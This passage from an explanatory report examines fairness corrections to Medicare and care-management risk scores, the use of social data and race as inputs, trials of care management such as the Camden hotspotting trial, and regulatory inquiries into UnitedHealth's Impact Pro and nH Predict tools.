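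That is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which label the check should favour. AEquity also compares the groups with each other, not with a measure of need. People about to have a hip replacement may look similar whatever their race, so hip replacement could pass the check as a label despite being a poor guide to who needs a care manager. And a fair label could fail if the high-risk patients in one group were younger or had different illnesses. Even when the check correctly rejects a label, someone has to find a better one, which Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge can be slow and expensive.

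They also tested AEquity on deaths in a national health survey. The difference between Black and White participants was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five. A model trained on five-year deaths with extra data from Black participants had a racial gap in accuracy up to 80% smaller than that of a model trained on one-year deaths without the extra data. The improvement is hard to interpret because the two models predicted different outcomes.

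### Correcting a group's average

A developer can also keep the label and require the model's predictions to reach a chosen average for each group. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, tested two ways of doing this for payments to Medicare Advantage plans. They used 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending for 4,398,035 people aged 65 and over in Traditional Medicare who were not dually eligible.

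An ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. Constrained regression does the same, but considers only weights that meet two conditions:

average of (ŷᵢ − yᵢ) over everyone in group *g* = *T(g)*, for each chosen group

sum of ŷᵢ over everyone = sum of yᵢ over everyone

- *yᵢ* is person *i*'s actual spending.
- *ŷᵢ* is the model's prediction, which adds up the weights for that person's age, sex, diagnoses and county.
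- *T(g)* is the target for group *g*, meaning how far its predictions should exceed its actual spending on average.

The second condition keeps the total budget the same. Race is not an input, so two people with the same age, sex, diagnoses and county get the same prediction. The regression can raise a group's average prediction only by giving more weight to characteristics that are common in that group, such as particular diagnoses.

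Post-processing is simpler. It keeps the same weights, adds a fixed amount to the prediction of everyone in a chosen group, and subtracts enough from other people's predictions to keep the total unchanged.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, all with either lung disease or diabetes. In group A, 80 have lung disease and 20 have diabetes, and in group B the numbers are reversed. Each illness costs an average of $10,000 per person in both groups. The goal is to raise group B's average prediction by $600.

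| Person | Ordinary regression | Constrained regression | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, lung disease | $10,000 | $9,000 | $9,400 |
| Group A, diabetes | $10,000 | $11,000 | $9,400 |
| Group B, lung disease | $10,000 | $9,000 | $10,600 |
| Group B, diabetes | $10,000 | $11,000 | $10,600 |

Both methods give group B an average of $10,600 and group A an average of $9,400. But constrained regression lowers the scores of the 20 people in group B who have lung disease and raises those of the 20 people in group A who have diabetes.

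To set targets for Medicare, the researchers fitted a regression to White beneficiaries only. They used it to estimate what people in four other groups would have cost if they had used care as White people did with the same age, sex, number of counted conditions, disability history and county. The table shows the effect on average payments:

| Group | Actual spending | Ordinary prediction minus actual | Target prediction minus actual |
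|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | $9,043 | −$448 | −$148 |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | $5,868 | +$1,513 | +$2,117 |
| Black | $7,734 | +$691 | +$1,209 |
| Hispanic | $6,550 | +$1,088 | +$1,601 |

Post-processing would offset these increases by lowering the prediction for each White beneficiary by about $68. The ordinary model's predictions for White beneficiaries were already $129 too low on average.

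The corrections barely reduced accuracy. Ordinary regression explained 12.7% of the variation in spending, and the corrected versions explained 12.6% or 12.7%. The average error, $8,359 with ordinary regression, rose by at most $21. A flat increase of $417 per person in each of the four groups gave similar results. In counties with greater social disadvantage, constrained regression generally raised predictions more than post-processing did, because it changes the payment for an illness as well as for a racial group. The Netherlands already uses constrained regression to set fair payments for people with several chronic illnesses.

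### From payment to selection

The study tested payments, but a group's average matters much less when a programme chooses individuals. A model could meet its target by raising predictions for healthy people who will never be near the top of the list. Reitsma and colleagues do not report who would have been in the top few percent, and readers can infer little about that from the small loss in overall accuracy.

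The fairness corrections would probably move few care management places to different patients. Constrained regression changed half of the payments for individual conditions by between −$68 and +$30, which is very little compared with the predicted costs of the sickest patients.

Post-processing has a similar problem, because the error grows with need but the correction does not. Rosa, the invented patient whose predicted cost of $9,600 left her below a $10,000 cut-off, would get a place if her score rose by $518, the increase for Black beneficiaries. But suppose the cut-off were $40,000 and, as before, only 80% of the need in her group became paid care. Without a correction, people in her group with needs between $40,000 and $50,000 would miss out. Adding $518 would admit only those with needs above about $49,350.

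A programme could use the same mathematics with a different condition, such as requiring people near the cut-off to have the same average illness in every group. It would then need a measure of illness to set the target. Diagnoses alone may not be enough, since Reitsma and colleagues note that underdiagnosis probably made their own targets too small. Any such correction also needs testing on new data. Modenesi and colleagues, who suggest recalibrating a score for the kinds of patients where it fails, warn against testing the correction on the data that revealed the error.

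### Why adding social data can lower the wrong scores

Many developers want to add facts about patients' lives, such as poverty, housing or transport, to risk scores. When a score is trained to predict cost, these facts can lower the scores of people with unmet needs, as location did for the woman in a town with few doctors.

Suppose 100 people have the same diagnoses. The 80 with a car cost $10,000 each, and the 20 without one cost $7,000 each because they miss appointments. A model that uses only diagnoses predicts $9,400 for all of them. If the developer adds car ownership, the model correctly predicts $7,000 for the 20 people without a car, and their scores fall by $2,400.

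Medicare data show a similar pattern. McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment*, found that Black and Hispanic beneficiaries had lower risk-adjusted spending than White beneficiaries, despite worse risk-adjusted health and ability to manage everyday activities. Spending was $574 lower for Black beneficiaries and $1,462 lower for Hispanic beneficiaries, according to Tradeoffs' *How a Medicare Payment Fix Could Worsen Disparities*. People who had not finished high school cost $85 less than others in the same county. McWilliams and colleagues conclude that adding social factors to spending models "may be counterproductive or accomplish little".

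A different label could change the result. If people without a car have more emergency visits, a model trained on those visits would raise their scores. A developer can check the effect of the new input by comparing each patient's score with and without it. If scores fall for people who report that they cannot get care, the input is probably harmful. When nobody can measure the true outcome, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also suggest simulating it under a range of assumptions to see whether an input helps under most of them.

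Payment systems can avoid the problem by keeping social data out of the spending prediction. ACO REACH, the Medicare model with fixed criteria for "high need" patients, has used individual and neighbourhood data to set a separate payment adjustment (Powell, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Policy Changes for Adjusting Payment to Address Health Disparities*). A care management programme could similarly reserve some places for people with a documented social need, whatever their predicted cost.

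### How much social data improves predictions

The results that look strongest come from Medicaid. In *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health*, Carroll, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied 61,850 members of a Medicaid ACO in the Chicago area, whose average age was 21.9. They compared a standard claims-based score with a machine-learning score that also used a survey of members' social needs, hospital alerts and information from care managers. Among people enrolled for more than a year, 41% of those in the top 5% by machine-learning score were among the costliest 5%, compared with 29% for the standard score.

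The new score also used more recent hospital data and a different algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of social data. The score predicted cost, so the gain may not mean that it found more people in need. Most of the researchers worked for the organisation that developed the score.

A larger Medicaid study better separated the contributions of different types of data. Researchers used data on 10 million patients from 26 states and Washington DC to predict emergency visits and hospital stays for problems that were not emergencies or that good outpatient care might have prevented. They excluded dually eligible people, and nearly two thirds of the wider population they drew on were children. With the best algorithm, adding the pattern of each patient's past care increased the share of future cases identified by 4.7 percentage points. County-level social data added another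 2.4 points, and individual social data then added no detectable improvement. The best model still identified only 11.3% of future cases.

The county data helped only XGBoost, which can learn, for example, that dirty air matters more for someone with lung disease. They did not help logistic regression, the kind of model Maryland uses. Maryland's neighbourhood inputs may still be useful, because its patients, time horizon and label differ from the study's. The individual social data in the Medicaid records also left out important needs, such as food and housing insecurity.

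Evidence from older patients is more limited. *Impact of social determinants of health on improving the LACE index* examined 316,558 hospital patients of all insurance types in Maryland in 2019. Adding individual and neighbourhood data to the LACE readmission score raised its c-statistic from 0.698 to 0.708, with slightly larger gains for Black patients and people aged 65 or over. In the veterans' health system, *Patient-Reported Social and Behavioral Determinants of Health and Estimated Risk of Hospitalization* found that adding answers from 4,685 high-risk patients improved a model based on their health records.

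It may be hard to identify social needs without asking patients. *Predicting health-related social needs in Medicaid and Medicare populations using machine learning* used health records and community data to predict who had a social need. The models' c-statistics ranged from 0.59 to 0.68, and the community data predicted less well than the health records. Screening only the people the models flagged would have missed many others with social needs. A nurse who asks a patient can also learn things that neighbourhood averages don't show, such as whether the patient has stopped driving.

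### The argument over race as an input

Supporters of using race argue that leaving it out can make predictions worse for the people this is meant to protect. If Black patients have more hospital stays than other patients with the same records, a model without race will underpredict their risk. Maryland's model corrects for such a difference by giving Black and Hispanic patients higher scores. In the large Medicaid study, the model identified a smaller share of Black patients' future visits when race was removed.

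Critics reply that race is a social category, and that including it in a formula can make the effects of differences in treatment or living conditions look biological. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes both positions and the concern that individuals will be judged by their group's average. Scoring people differently based on their recorded race also raises legal questions.

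Including race in a score can also carry past patterns of care into its predictions. Coots and colleagues describe a heart failure score that predicts a lower risk of dying in hospital for Black patients because they died less often in the data used to build it. One possible reason is that the Black patients who reached specialist care had better access to doctors than most Black patients. At a hospital whose Black patients had worse access, the score could underestimate their risk and make them less likely to receive specialist care.

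The same thing would happen with Medicare spending. An input for each racial group, like Maryland's, would make the group's average prediction match its actual average spending. Based on figures from Reitsma and colleagues, adding race would therefore lower the average prediction by about $691 for Black beneficiaries and $1,088 for Hispanic beneficiaries. This is a strong argument against including race when a programme ranks people by predicted cost, but a much weaker one when the model predicts avoidable hospital events.

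Including race may also change fewer decisions than either side expects. Coots and colleagues compared two diabetes models that differed only in whether they used race. The model without race underestimated risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people, but both models gave 94% of people the same screening recommendation. Using race increased the estimated overall benefit of screening by only 0.2%, because the people whose recommendation changed were mostly near the cut-off, where screening does little good or harm.

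The effect on care management may also be small. Suppose adding race replaces 100 patients whose monthly risk is 1.0% with 100 whose risk is 1.3%, about the difference that Maryland's weights imply. The programme would then have the chance to prevent an average of only 0.3 more avoidable events a month. The change would matter more to the 200 people who gained or lost a place than to the programme's total results.

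Sometimes developers can replace race with a better measurement. Early formulas for kidney function included race, and many hospitals responded to criticism by dropping the adjustment, which made Black patients look less healthy than they probably were. Researchers later replaced race with cystatin C, a substance measured in the blood, and the new formula was approximately accurate. For a care management score, blood pressure readings or questions about bathing and dressing might capture some of what race stands in for. Until a programme has such data, the case for using race depends on whether it moves sicker people up the list, which the programme has to check against a measure other than the score's own label.

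### What old records cannot reveal

These simulations used past data and did not assign anyone a care manager. Suppose a corrected score would have replaced 60 people on last year's list with 60 others, 12 of whom were hospitalized that year. The records show those 12 hospital stays, but not how many a care manager would have prevented, whether the 60 would have answered the care manager's calls, or what the people they replaced would have lost.

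Reitsma and colleagues did not model how insurers would respond to higher payments for some groups or whether members would notice any difference. A plan could receive the extra $518 for a Black member and spend none of it on her care. *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, says that changes to algorithms alone cannot eliminate health disparities.

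Few studies go beyond simulation. TechTarget reports that a systematic review found that many health care algorithms, including some that use race, reduced racial disparities. But 51 of the review's 63 studies were modelling studies, and only a few followed patients before and after a change.

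## Trials of care management for people selected as high-risk

Some researchers have used randomised trials or matched comparisons to test care management on the people a programme selected, rather than only analysing old records. These designs matter because a before-and-after comparison can make an ineffective programme look successful.

### Why costs fall after a bad year

Programmes tend to find people in a bad year. Some of them are ill every year, but others have had a fall or a bout of pneumonia that will not recur, so the group's average use falls even if nobody helps. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When the average and the spread stay about the same from year to year, its expected size is:

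next year's distance from average = *r* × this year's distance from average

Here *r* is the correlation between people's use in the two years, and the distances are in standard deviations. If *r* is 0.4, a group that is 2 standard deviations above average this year will be about 0.8 above average next year.

Suppose average spending is $15,000 and the standard deviation is $20,000. The selected group cost $55,000 each this year and will cost about $31,000 each next year with no help at all. A programme that charged $5,000 per patient could point to a fall of $24,000 and appear to save nearly five times its cost. (Real spending is very uneven, so the formula is only approximate.)

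When people are selected by predicted risk instead of last year's cost, their costs still tend to fall afterward even without care management, because recent hospital use raises most risk scores. A well-calibrated score allows for this fall, so comparing actual costs with predicted costs is better than comparing them with last year's. But the people who accept a care manager may differ from others with the same score.

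### The Camden trial

The best-known trial took place in Camden, New Jersey, where 37% of residents lived below the poverty line in 2017. The Camden Coalition, a local organisation founded by the doctor Jeffrey Brenner, had become famous for helping people who were repeatedly hospitalised, and federal money had spread its approach to other cities. The early evidence included a before-and-after comparison of 36 patients. *Effects of a Community-Based Care Management Model for Super-Utilizers* points out that this comparison did not control for regression to the mean.

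The Coalition then agreed to a randomised trial, which Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) report in *Health Care Hotspotting*. Staff selected patients from daily hospital data using fixed criteria rather than a risk score. Patients had to be in hospital, with at least one other admission in the previous six months and at least two chronic conditions. They also needed at least two further signs of complexity, such as taking five or more medicines, having a mental illness or being homeless. People who met the criteria were less than 0.5% of Camden's population but accounted for 11% of its hospital spending.

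Of 1,442 eligible patients, 809 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 800 to the programme or to usual care, and could analyse 782. Medicare was the main insurer for 48% of them, but only 27.5% were 65 or over. At least a fifth therefore had Medicare before 65, presumably mostly because of a disability.

Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients at home, went with them to appointments, checked their medicines and helped them apply for benefits. Patients had an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls, and half stayed in the programme for more than three months.

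Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of patients in the programme and 61.7% of the control group had been readmitted. After adjustment, the readmission rate was 0.8 percentage points higher in the programme group (95% confidence interval −6.0 to 7.6). The researchers also found no effect on the number of readmissions, days in hospital, hospital costs or deaths. The only clear gain was a 4.6-percentage-point increase in the share of people receiving food assistance.

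Patients in the programme were 38 percentage points less likely to have an admission in the six months after they enrolled than in the six months before, but the control group had a similar fall. Without the control group, this before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look very effective. The result also depended on the baseline period, because the same patients were 29 points more likely to have an admission in the six months after enrolment than in the period 12 to 18 months before it.

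The trial was large enough to rule out a fall in the readmission rate of more than about 6 percentage points, but not a smaller fall that might still be worthwhile. In earlier trials, programmes that helped Medicare patients after discharge had cut readmissions by 15% to 45%. Most of those programmes served patients who were older, had fewer social problems and had previously used hospitals about half as much.

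A 2026 review, *Patient Engagement Interventions to Improve Medication Management of Older Patients*, found a similarly favourable result for older people leaving hospital. In its pooled analysis of four reports, programmes that made patients partners in decisions about their care roughly halved the odds of readmission (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.85). However, three of the four reports come from one research group and date from the 2000s, and the results varied considerably. The review also did not study people selected by a risk score, so it adds little new evidence on selection.

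### Why readmissions did not fall

One possible explanation was that the programme was poorly delivered. The Coalition aimed to visit patients within five days of their return home and get them to a doctor's office within seven, but it met both goals for only 28% of patients. Another possible explanation was that coordinating care is not enough for people with such complex problems. Brenner favoured this explanation, telling the New York Times that "We're coordinating to nowhere, essentially", because patients lacked housing and other support.

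Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues (2024) tested these explanations in *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination*. They linked 561 of the participants to Medicaid records, which showed visits to doctors' offices as well as hospitals:

| Outcome among Medicaid members | Usual care | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Office visit within 14 days | 27.1% | 42.4% |
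| Office visit within 180 days | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Hospital readmission within 180 days | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Emergency visit within 180 days | 53.6% | 54.1% |

The programme clearly got more people to a doctor, by about as much as programmes that others had called successful. The differences in readmissions and emergency visits could easily be due to chance. The increase in doctor visits weakens the argument that the Coalition simply failed to deliver its own programme, but does not rule it out, since more than half of the patients still had no office visit within two weeks. The Coalition has since added housing and legal services, according to J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States*.

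Kangovi and Grande (2020), in *Don't Throw Cold Water On Health Care's Hot Spotters*, object to drawing a general lesson from one programme, which they compare to deciding that pills are bad because one pill failed. They cite a Chicago trial in which housing and case management for homeless patients cut hospital stays by 29%. They also cite three Philadelphia trials, which they helped to run, where support from community health workers cut total hospital days by two thirds. Finkelstein and colleagues reply that the Philadelphia programme did not reduce readmissions either. Both could be right, because a programme can shorten people's stays without changing how many are readmitted.

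The Coalition's own researchers argued that patients who took part fully did benefit, even though the trial's average result didn't show it. *Dosage and Outcomes in a Complex Care Intervention* (2023), which looked only at the 393 patients in the programme, linked the amount of help they received to their later hospital use. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because patients who are back in hospital cannot receive home visits, and healthier patients may be easier to work with.

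In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) compared programme and control patients who were equally likely to engage with the programme. They predicted engagement using a model trained on the programme's patients, with only facts known before random assignment. Among the 20% of patients most likely to engage, 19.0% of programme patients and 31.2% of control patients returned to hospital within 30 days. Within 180 days, the figures were 53.2% and 66.2%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

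These results come from only 156 people and several overlapping tests. The model may also have biased the results in the programme's favour. Patients who soon returned to hospital had less chance to engage, so a model that fitted the programme's patients too closely would tend to put the healthier ones in its top group, without doing the same for the control group. To limit this problem, the researchers used cross-validation, repeatedly testing the model on patients left out of its training. A new trial among people likely to engage would be a much stronger test.

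Selecting people this way would also change who gets help, so a programme could improve its results by leaving out some of the people it was set up to serve. Homeless people made up 9.8% of all participants but 3.8% of those most likely to engage, and nobody in that group had a recent arrest. The share of Black patients fell from 55% to 45%, while the share of Hispanic patients rose from 30% to 53%. The Camden Coalition's *Randomized controlled trial* describes people with unstable housing, recent contact with the justice system or behavioural health needs as among the least likely to engage.

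### Medicare's own demonstrations

In the 2000s, Medicare ran a larger set of trials called the Coordinated Care Demonstration. Fifteen organisations, including hospitals, a hospice and commercial firms, designed their own programmes for chronically ill people in Traditional Medicare. Researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a programme or to usual care. *Effects of care coordination on hospitalization, quality of care* (Peikes, Chen and colleagues, 2009) reported early results. CMS extended 11 of the programmes.

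*Six Features Of Medicare Coordinated Care Demonstration Programs That Cut Hospital Admissions* (Brown, Peikes and colleagues, 2012) analysed six years of data on nearly 22,000 patients in 11 demonstration programmes. Only two programmes reduced hospital stays across all their enrollees, by 11% and 12%. None reduced Medicare's spending on care for its enrollees as a whole, even before counting the fees Medicare paid the programme.

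Results were better for people at higher risk. The researchers identified them with a simple rule that didn't require a statistical model. People with heart failure, coronary artery disease or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease qualified if they had at least one hospital stay in the past year. Those with another listed condition, such as diabetes or dementia, needed two stays in two years to qualify. About 18% of Medicare beneficiaries qualified, and they accounted for 37% of the next year's spending in Traditional Medicare.

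Four programmes reduced hospital stays in this group:

| Programme | High-risk patients | Yearly stays per 100 people, usual care | Change in stays | Change in monthly Medicare spending per person, including fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Quality Partners, Pennsylvania | 273 | 90 | −33% | −$293 |
| Mercy Medical Center, Iowa | 904 | 103 | −15% | +$131 |
| Hospice of the Valley, Arizona | 1,138 | 134 | −12% | +$66 |
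| Washington University, St. Louis | 1,975 | 163 | −8% | +$61 |
| All four | 4,290 | 138 | −11% | +$55 |

None of the spending changes in the last column was statistically significant. Taken at face value, the combined figures mean that Medicare paid about $4,500 for each hospital stay avoided, after subtracting what it saved on care. That might be good value for patients, but it does not save Medicare money. Brown and colleagues estimate that fees needed to be about $125 to $150 a month to pay for themselves.

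The researchers chose the high-risk groups after the trial had begun, which makes chance findings more likely, but chance is unlikely to explain all the results. They tested 11 programmes in four overlapping groups. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about two results in a programme's favour across the 44 comparisons, and they found 11 such results. The combined 11% reduction in hospital stays is probably too optimistic because it covers only the four programmes that did well and leaves out the seven that did not reduce stays in any high-risk group.

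Most of these programmes therefore seem to have needed high-risk patients to show a clear effect, but having such patients was not enough. The successful programmes were more likely to have nurses who met patients in person about once a month, knew the patients' doctors and saw patients in hospital. The comparison included only nine programmes, too few to tell which of these features mattered.

The Congressional Budget Office reviewed 34 such programmes in 2012, including the Coordinated Care ones. On average, they had little or no effect on hospital admissions. In nearly every programme, spending, including fees, stayed the same or rose. Programmes with more face-to-face contact did better, but on average still did not save enough to cover their fees. Nelson (2012) gives the fuller account in *Lessons from Medicare's Demonstration Projects on Disease Management and Care Coordination*.

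Telephone programmes did especially poorly. *Results of the Medicare Health Support Disease-Management Pilot Program* (McCall and Cromwell, 2011) evaluated eight commercial programmes that relied on nurse call centres. According to MDedge's *Disease Management Program Fails to Cut Medicare Costs*, McCall and Cromwell concluded that phone contact or an occasional visit was unlikely to save as much as Congress had hoped. One reason was that patients often got worse and went to hospital before the programme could respond. A more accurate score would not solve that problem if it still relied on claims that arrive weeks late.

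### Choosing by predicted benefit in Wisconsin

If risk alone is a poor guide, a programme could try to select the people it will help most. UW Health in Wisconsin tried this by supplementing its risk score with a benefit score, which estimates how much care management would lower a patient's Medicare payments over a year. Important inputs to the benefit score include dementia, liver disease, the number of medicines, missed appointments and use of the online patient portal.

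UW Health built the benefit score mostly from patients in its older, more intensive programme and then used it to help choose patients for the newer one. Its researchers compared 489 patients in the older programme with 1,550 matched patients, and 830 patients in the newer one with 2,368 matched patients. An "event" in the table is a month in which a patient had at least one unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit. Negative numbers mean enrolled patients did worse.

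| Patients | Events avoided per 100 patients in a year (95% confidence interval) | Medicare savings per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Older programme, high predicted benefit | 117 (51 to 202) | $1,151,000 |
| Older programme, low predicted benefit | 9 (−65 to 97) | −$272,000 |
| Newer programme, high risk and high predicted benefit | 65 (1 to 128) | $892,000 |
| Newer programme, high risk and low predicted benefit | 11 (−64 to 100) | −$59,000 |
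| Newer programme, moderate risk and high predicted benefit | −72 (−156 to 0) | −$450,000 |
| Newer programme, moderate risk and low predicted benefit | −47 (−112 to 8) | −$183,000 |
| Newer programme, everyone | 0 (−43 to 44) | −$34,000 |

Only the first of the savings figures is statistically significant. It is also the least surprising, because the score was trained on data from many of the same patients. The researchers found that correcting for this overlap made no difference.

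In the newer programme, which is the real test of the score, high-risk patients with high predicted benefit avoided 65 events and those with low predicted benefit avoided 11. The score was meant to find this kind of difference, but both estimates are very uncertain. If they are treated as independent, the difference of 54 events has a margin of error of about 104 either way, so it may be due to chance. Among moderate-risk patients, the score did not work.

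Overall, the newer programme avoided no events. UW Health also changed the staffing, the amount of contact and the range of patients, so this result does not show that selecting by benefit is worse than selecting by risk. To compare the two scores, UW Health would have needed to use both in the same programme.

### Heart failure outreach guided by a prediction

*On the Impact of Predictive Analytics–Driven Disease Management Interventions* (2022) came closer to comparing two ways of selecting people for the same programme. It studied a Medicare Advantage insurer's members with heart failure from 2013 to 2018. The insurer used a model with about 500 variables to predict hospital stays within six months. Nurses called as many of the highest-scored members as they had time for, as well as members the insurer had found in other ways. The nurses did not know how each member had been found.

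The researchers matched 1,592 members chosen by the model with 1,592 whom the insurer had found in other ways. They matched them on age, sex, the timing of the outreach and a standard score for current illness. The average predicted chance of a hospital stay was 77% in the model-selected group and 39% in the comparison group. Even so, the model-selected group was 4 percentage points less likely to have an emergency visit in the following year. Its outpatient spending was $1,517 lower, but total medical spending did not differ significantly (difference −$965, 95% confidence interval −$3,277 to $1,347).

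The researchers argue that the model found people whom the nurses could help more. To check what would have happened without the nurses' calls, they looked at similar members who received none. Among these members, those with high predicted risk did worse than those with low predicted risk, as expected. If the calls removed or reversed that difference, they must have helped the high-risk group more.

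That argument depends on the uncalled members being truly similar, and the spending figures suggest they were not:

| Medical spending in the following year | Called | Not called |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted risk | $27,308 | $18,065 |
| Low predicted risk | $27,749 | $15,454 |

Spending was $9,000 to $12,000 higher for members whom nurses called than for the matched comparison group. This is much more likely because the called members were already sicker, despite the matching, than because the calls raised their spending. Their somewhat higher illness scores also suggest this. The study is therefore only weak evidence for selecting people with the model. One of its researchers worked for Independence Blue Cross, an insurer.

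### How far to trust matching

UW Health started with 18,406 facts about each patient and used 37 of them to estimate the patient's chance of enrolling, known as a propensity score. It then looked for matches with similar scores among people who had not enrolled. If the two groups have had equally bad years, regression to the mean should affect both equally, so matching is much better than a before-and-after comparison.

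Matching cannot account for facts that nobody recorded. Suppose a programme has no effect, and the chance of a hospital stay is 20% for people with good family support and 40% for people without it. If 70% of those who enrol have such support, compared with 50% of their matches, 26% of the enrolled patients and 30% of their matches will have a stay, so the programme will appear to prevent four stays per 100 patients. The heart failure study suggests that matching can also make a programme look worse than it is, when nurses call people who are sicker than their records show.

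Matched groups can still differ. In UW Health's newer programme, all the enrolled patients in the high-risk group had a risk above 13%, but only 75% of their matches did. The enrolled patients had also cost $28,430 each in the previous year, compared with $24,270 for the matches. The analysis compared changes over time, which removes constant differences between the groups but not temporary ones, such as a period of poor health that was about to end.

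Matched studies are most convincing when the apparent effect is large compared with the differences that remain between the groups after matching. Most of these studies cannot reliably detect a saving of a few percent, which may be all a good programme can achieve.

### Effects by race, income and dual eligibility

The main results of these studies do not compare effects for Black and White patients, for patients with higher and lower incomes, or for those with and without Medicaid. The Camden researchers planned to compare patients by previous admissions and preferred language. Among the 144 patients who preferred a language other than English, the programme's estimated effect was an 8.5-point rise in readmissions, but the true effect could have been anything from a 9-point fall to a 26-point rise.

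The Camden trial still provides evidence about disadvantaged patients, who made up most of its participants. About 55% were Black and 30% were Hispanic. Medicaid covered 70% but was the main insurer for only 45%, so roughly a quarter were probably dually eligible. The lack of an overall effect therefore applies mainly to Black and Hispanic patients, but it doesn't show whether one group benefited more than another.

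Volunteers for the Coordinated Care Demonstration were more educated than Medicare beneficiaries as a whole and less likely to be Hispanic, to be under 65 or to get help from Medicaid with their Medicare premiums. The fall in hospital stays among the demonstration's high-risk patients may therefore not extend to people who did not volunteer.

UW Health's figures show how choosing patients by predicted benefit could affect income groups. Among moderate-risk patients in the newer programme, 11% of those with high predicted benefit had Medicaid, compared with 20% of those with low predicted benefit. Among high-risk patients, the shares were almost equal (26% and 27%). Only 42 of the 830 patients were non-White or Hispanic, far too few to measure an effect for them separately.

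Small samples are a general problem for comparing effects between groups. A trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between two equally large groups as to detect an overall effect of the same size. The Camden trial, with 800 people, could reliably detect an overall effect of about 10 points. It would have needed about 3,200 people to detect a 10-point difference in effect between, say, people with and without Medicaid.

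### A trial of two selection rules

None of the trials or matched studies above made a randomized comparison of two selection rules and measured how each affected disadvantaged groups. Such a trial could still offer help to everyone whom both rules would choose.

Suppose the hypothetical programme with 10,000 people and 300 places ranks everyone twice, once by predicted cost and once by predicted health needs. The 180 people in the top 300 on both lists all get a place. Another 120 people are in the top 300 only by predicted cost, and 120 only by predicted health needs. A lottery gives the remaining 120 places to 60 people from each of these two groups.

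Comparing winners with losers shows how much care management helps the people on whom the two rules disagree, and the choice between the rules depends only on that effect. Suppose care management avoids 3 hospital stays per 100 people who are only on the cost list, like the invented patient Frank, and 7.5 per 100 people who are only on the health list, like the invented patient Irene. Changing from cost to health needs would then avoid about 5 more stays a year.

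The same data would show the effect on fairness. If 24 of the people only on the cost list and 48 of those only on the health list were dually eligible, switching from the cost list to the health list would give dually eligible people 24 more places. The lottery would also show whether those places improved their health.

With Frank's and Irene's risks, a trial would need about 3,200 people in each of the four lottery groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects. That is more than 50 programmes of this size, and separate results for dually eligible people would require an even larger trial. A national insurer or Medicare could run such a trial, but a single ACO could not.

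Researchers could instead randomly assign whole practices to one list or the other, which would also test how doctors and nurses use each list. But since 60% of the people chosen would be the same on both lists, any difference between the two groups of practices would be small and hard to detect.

With either design, the researchers should count everyone offered a place, including those who refuse or never answer the phone. Otherwise they could not tell when a rule selects people in need whom the programme then fails to reach. They should also measure deaths, patients' own ratings of their health and their ability to manage everyday tasks. If they counted only hospital stays, care management could look harmful when a nurse persuades someone who has been avoiding hospital to go.

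## Inquiries, lawsuits and legal duties

Regulators, Senate investigators and courts can demand documents that researchers cannot get. Most of what they have obtained from Medicare Advantage insurers concerns refusals to pay for care, not how insurers select people for care management.

### New York's letter to UnitedHealth

On 25 October 2019, the day after the audit of Impact Pro appeared, two New York officials wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the score. They were Linda Lacewell, head of the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers, and Howard Zucker, the state's health commissioner. They told the company to show that the score was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* quotes their demand for proof that the score did not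 "perpetuate racially disparate impacts".

That test covers unintended harm, and a score can fail it without using race. UnitedHealth replied publicly that the model predicted cost well, but that did not address unintended harm.

The letter was the first step in an investigation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. According to the letter, state law bars insurers from relying on, producing or advancing a discriminatory algorithm. That wording could apply to UnitedHealth as the score's maker, but probably not to a hospital that bought the score. No finding, fine or settlement appears to have been published in the seven years since. The inquiry may have ended privately, but there is no public record of whether the product changed.

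The same department issued broader guidance in July 2024. Insurers must test outside data and AI systems for unfair discrimination and, if they find a disproportionate effect on some group, look for a less biased alternative, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. The search for an alternative matters because it can succeed, as when a new label removed most of the measured bias in Impact Pro. But the guidance covers only underwriting and pricing, not how insurers select patients for care management.

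### nH Predict and the end of covered care

nH Predict, a tool from the company naviHealth, forecasts how long older people will need rehabilitation or nursing in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. Optum bought naviHealth in 2020. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a facility in June 2019. A naviHealth document projected 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients", and the patient's lawyer said naviHealth issued a denial on day 17. If 16.6 days was an average, some of those similar patients must have needed longer.

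nH Predict bears on when a plan stops paying for care that it covers, whereas a care management score helps decide who is offered extra help. A patient whose coverage is ending gets a written notice and can appeal. Someone whom a care management score ranks too low gets no notice and probably doesn't know that the score exists. The nH Predict dispute is therefore poor evidence about care management scores, but it does show what outsiders can learn about an insurer's prediction tool when they have legal powers.

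Both kinds of tool could also perpetuate past under-treatment. If people in one group used to leave nursing facilities too early, a model trained on their stays would predict stays that are too short for later patients in that group. None of the inquiries or court records described here breaks down nH Predict's results by race or income, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this has happened.

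### The allegations and the reply

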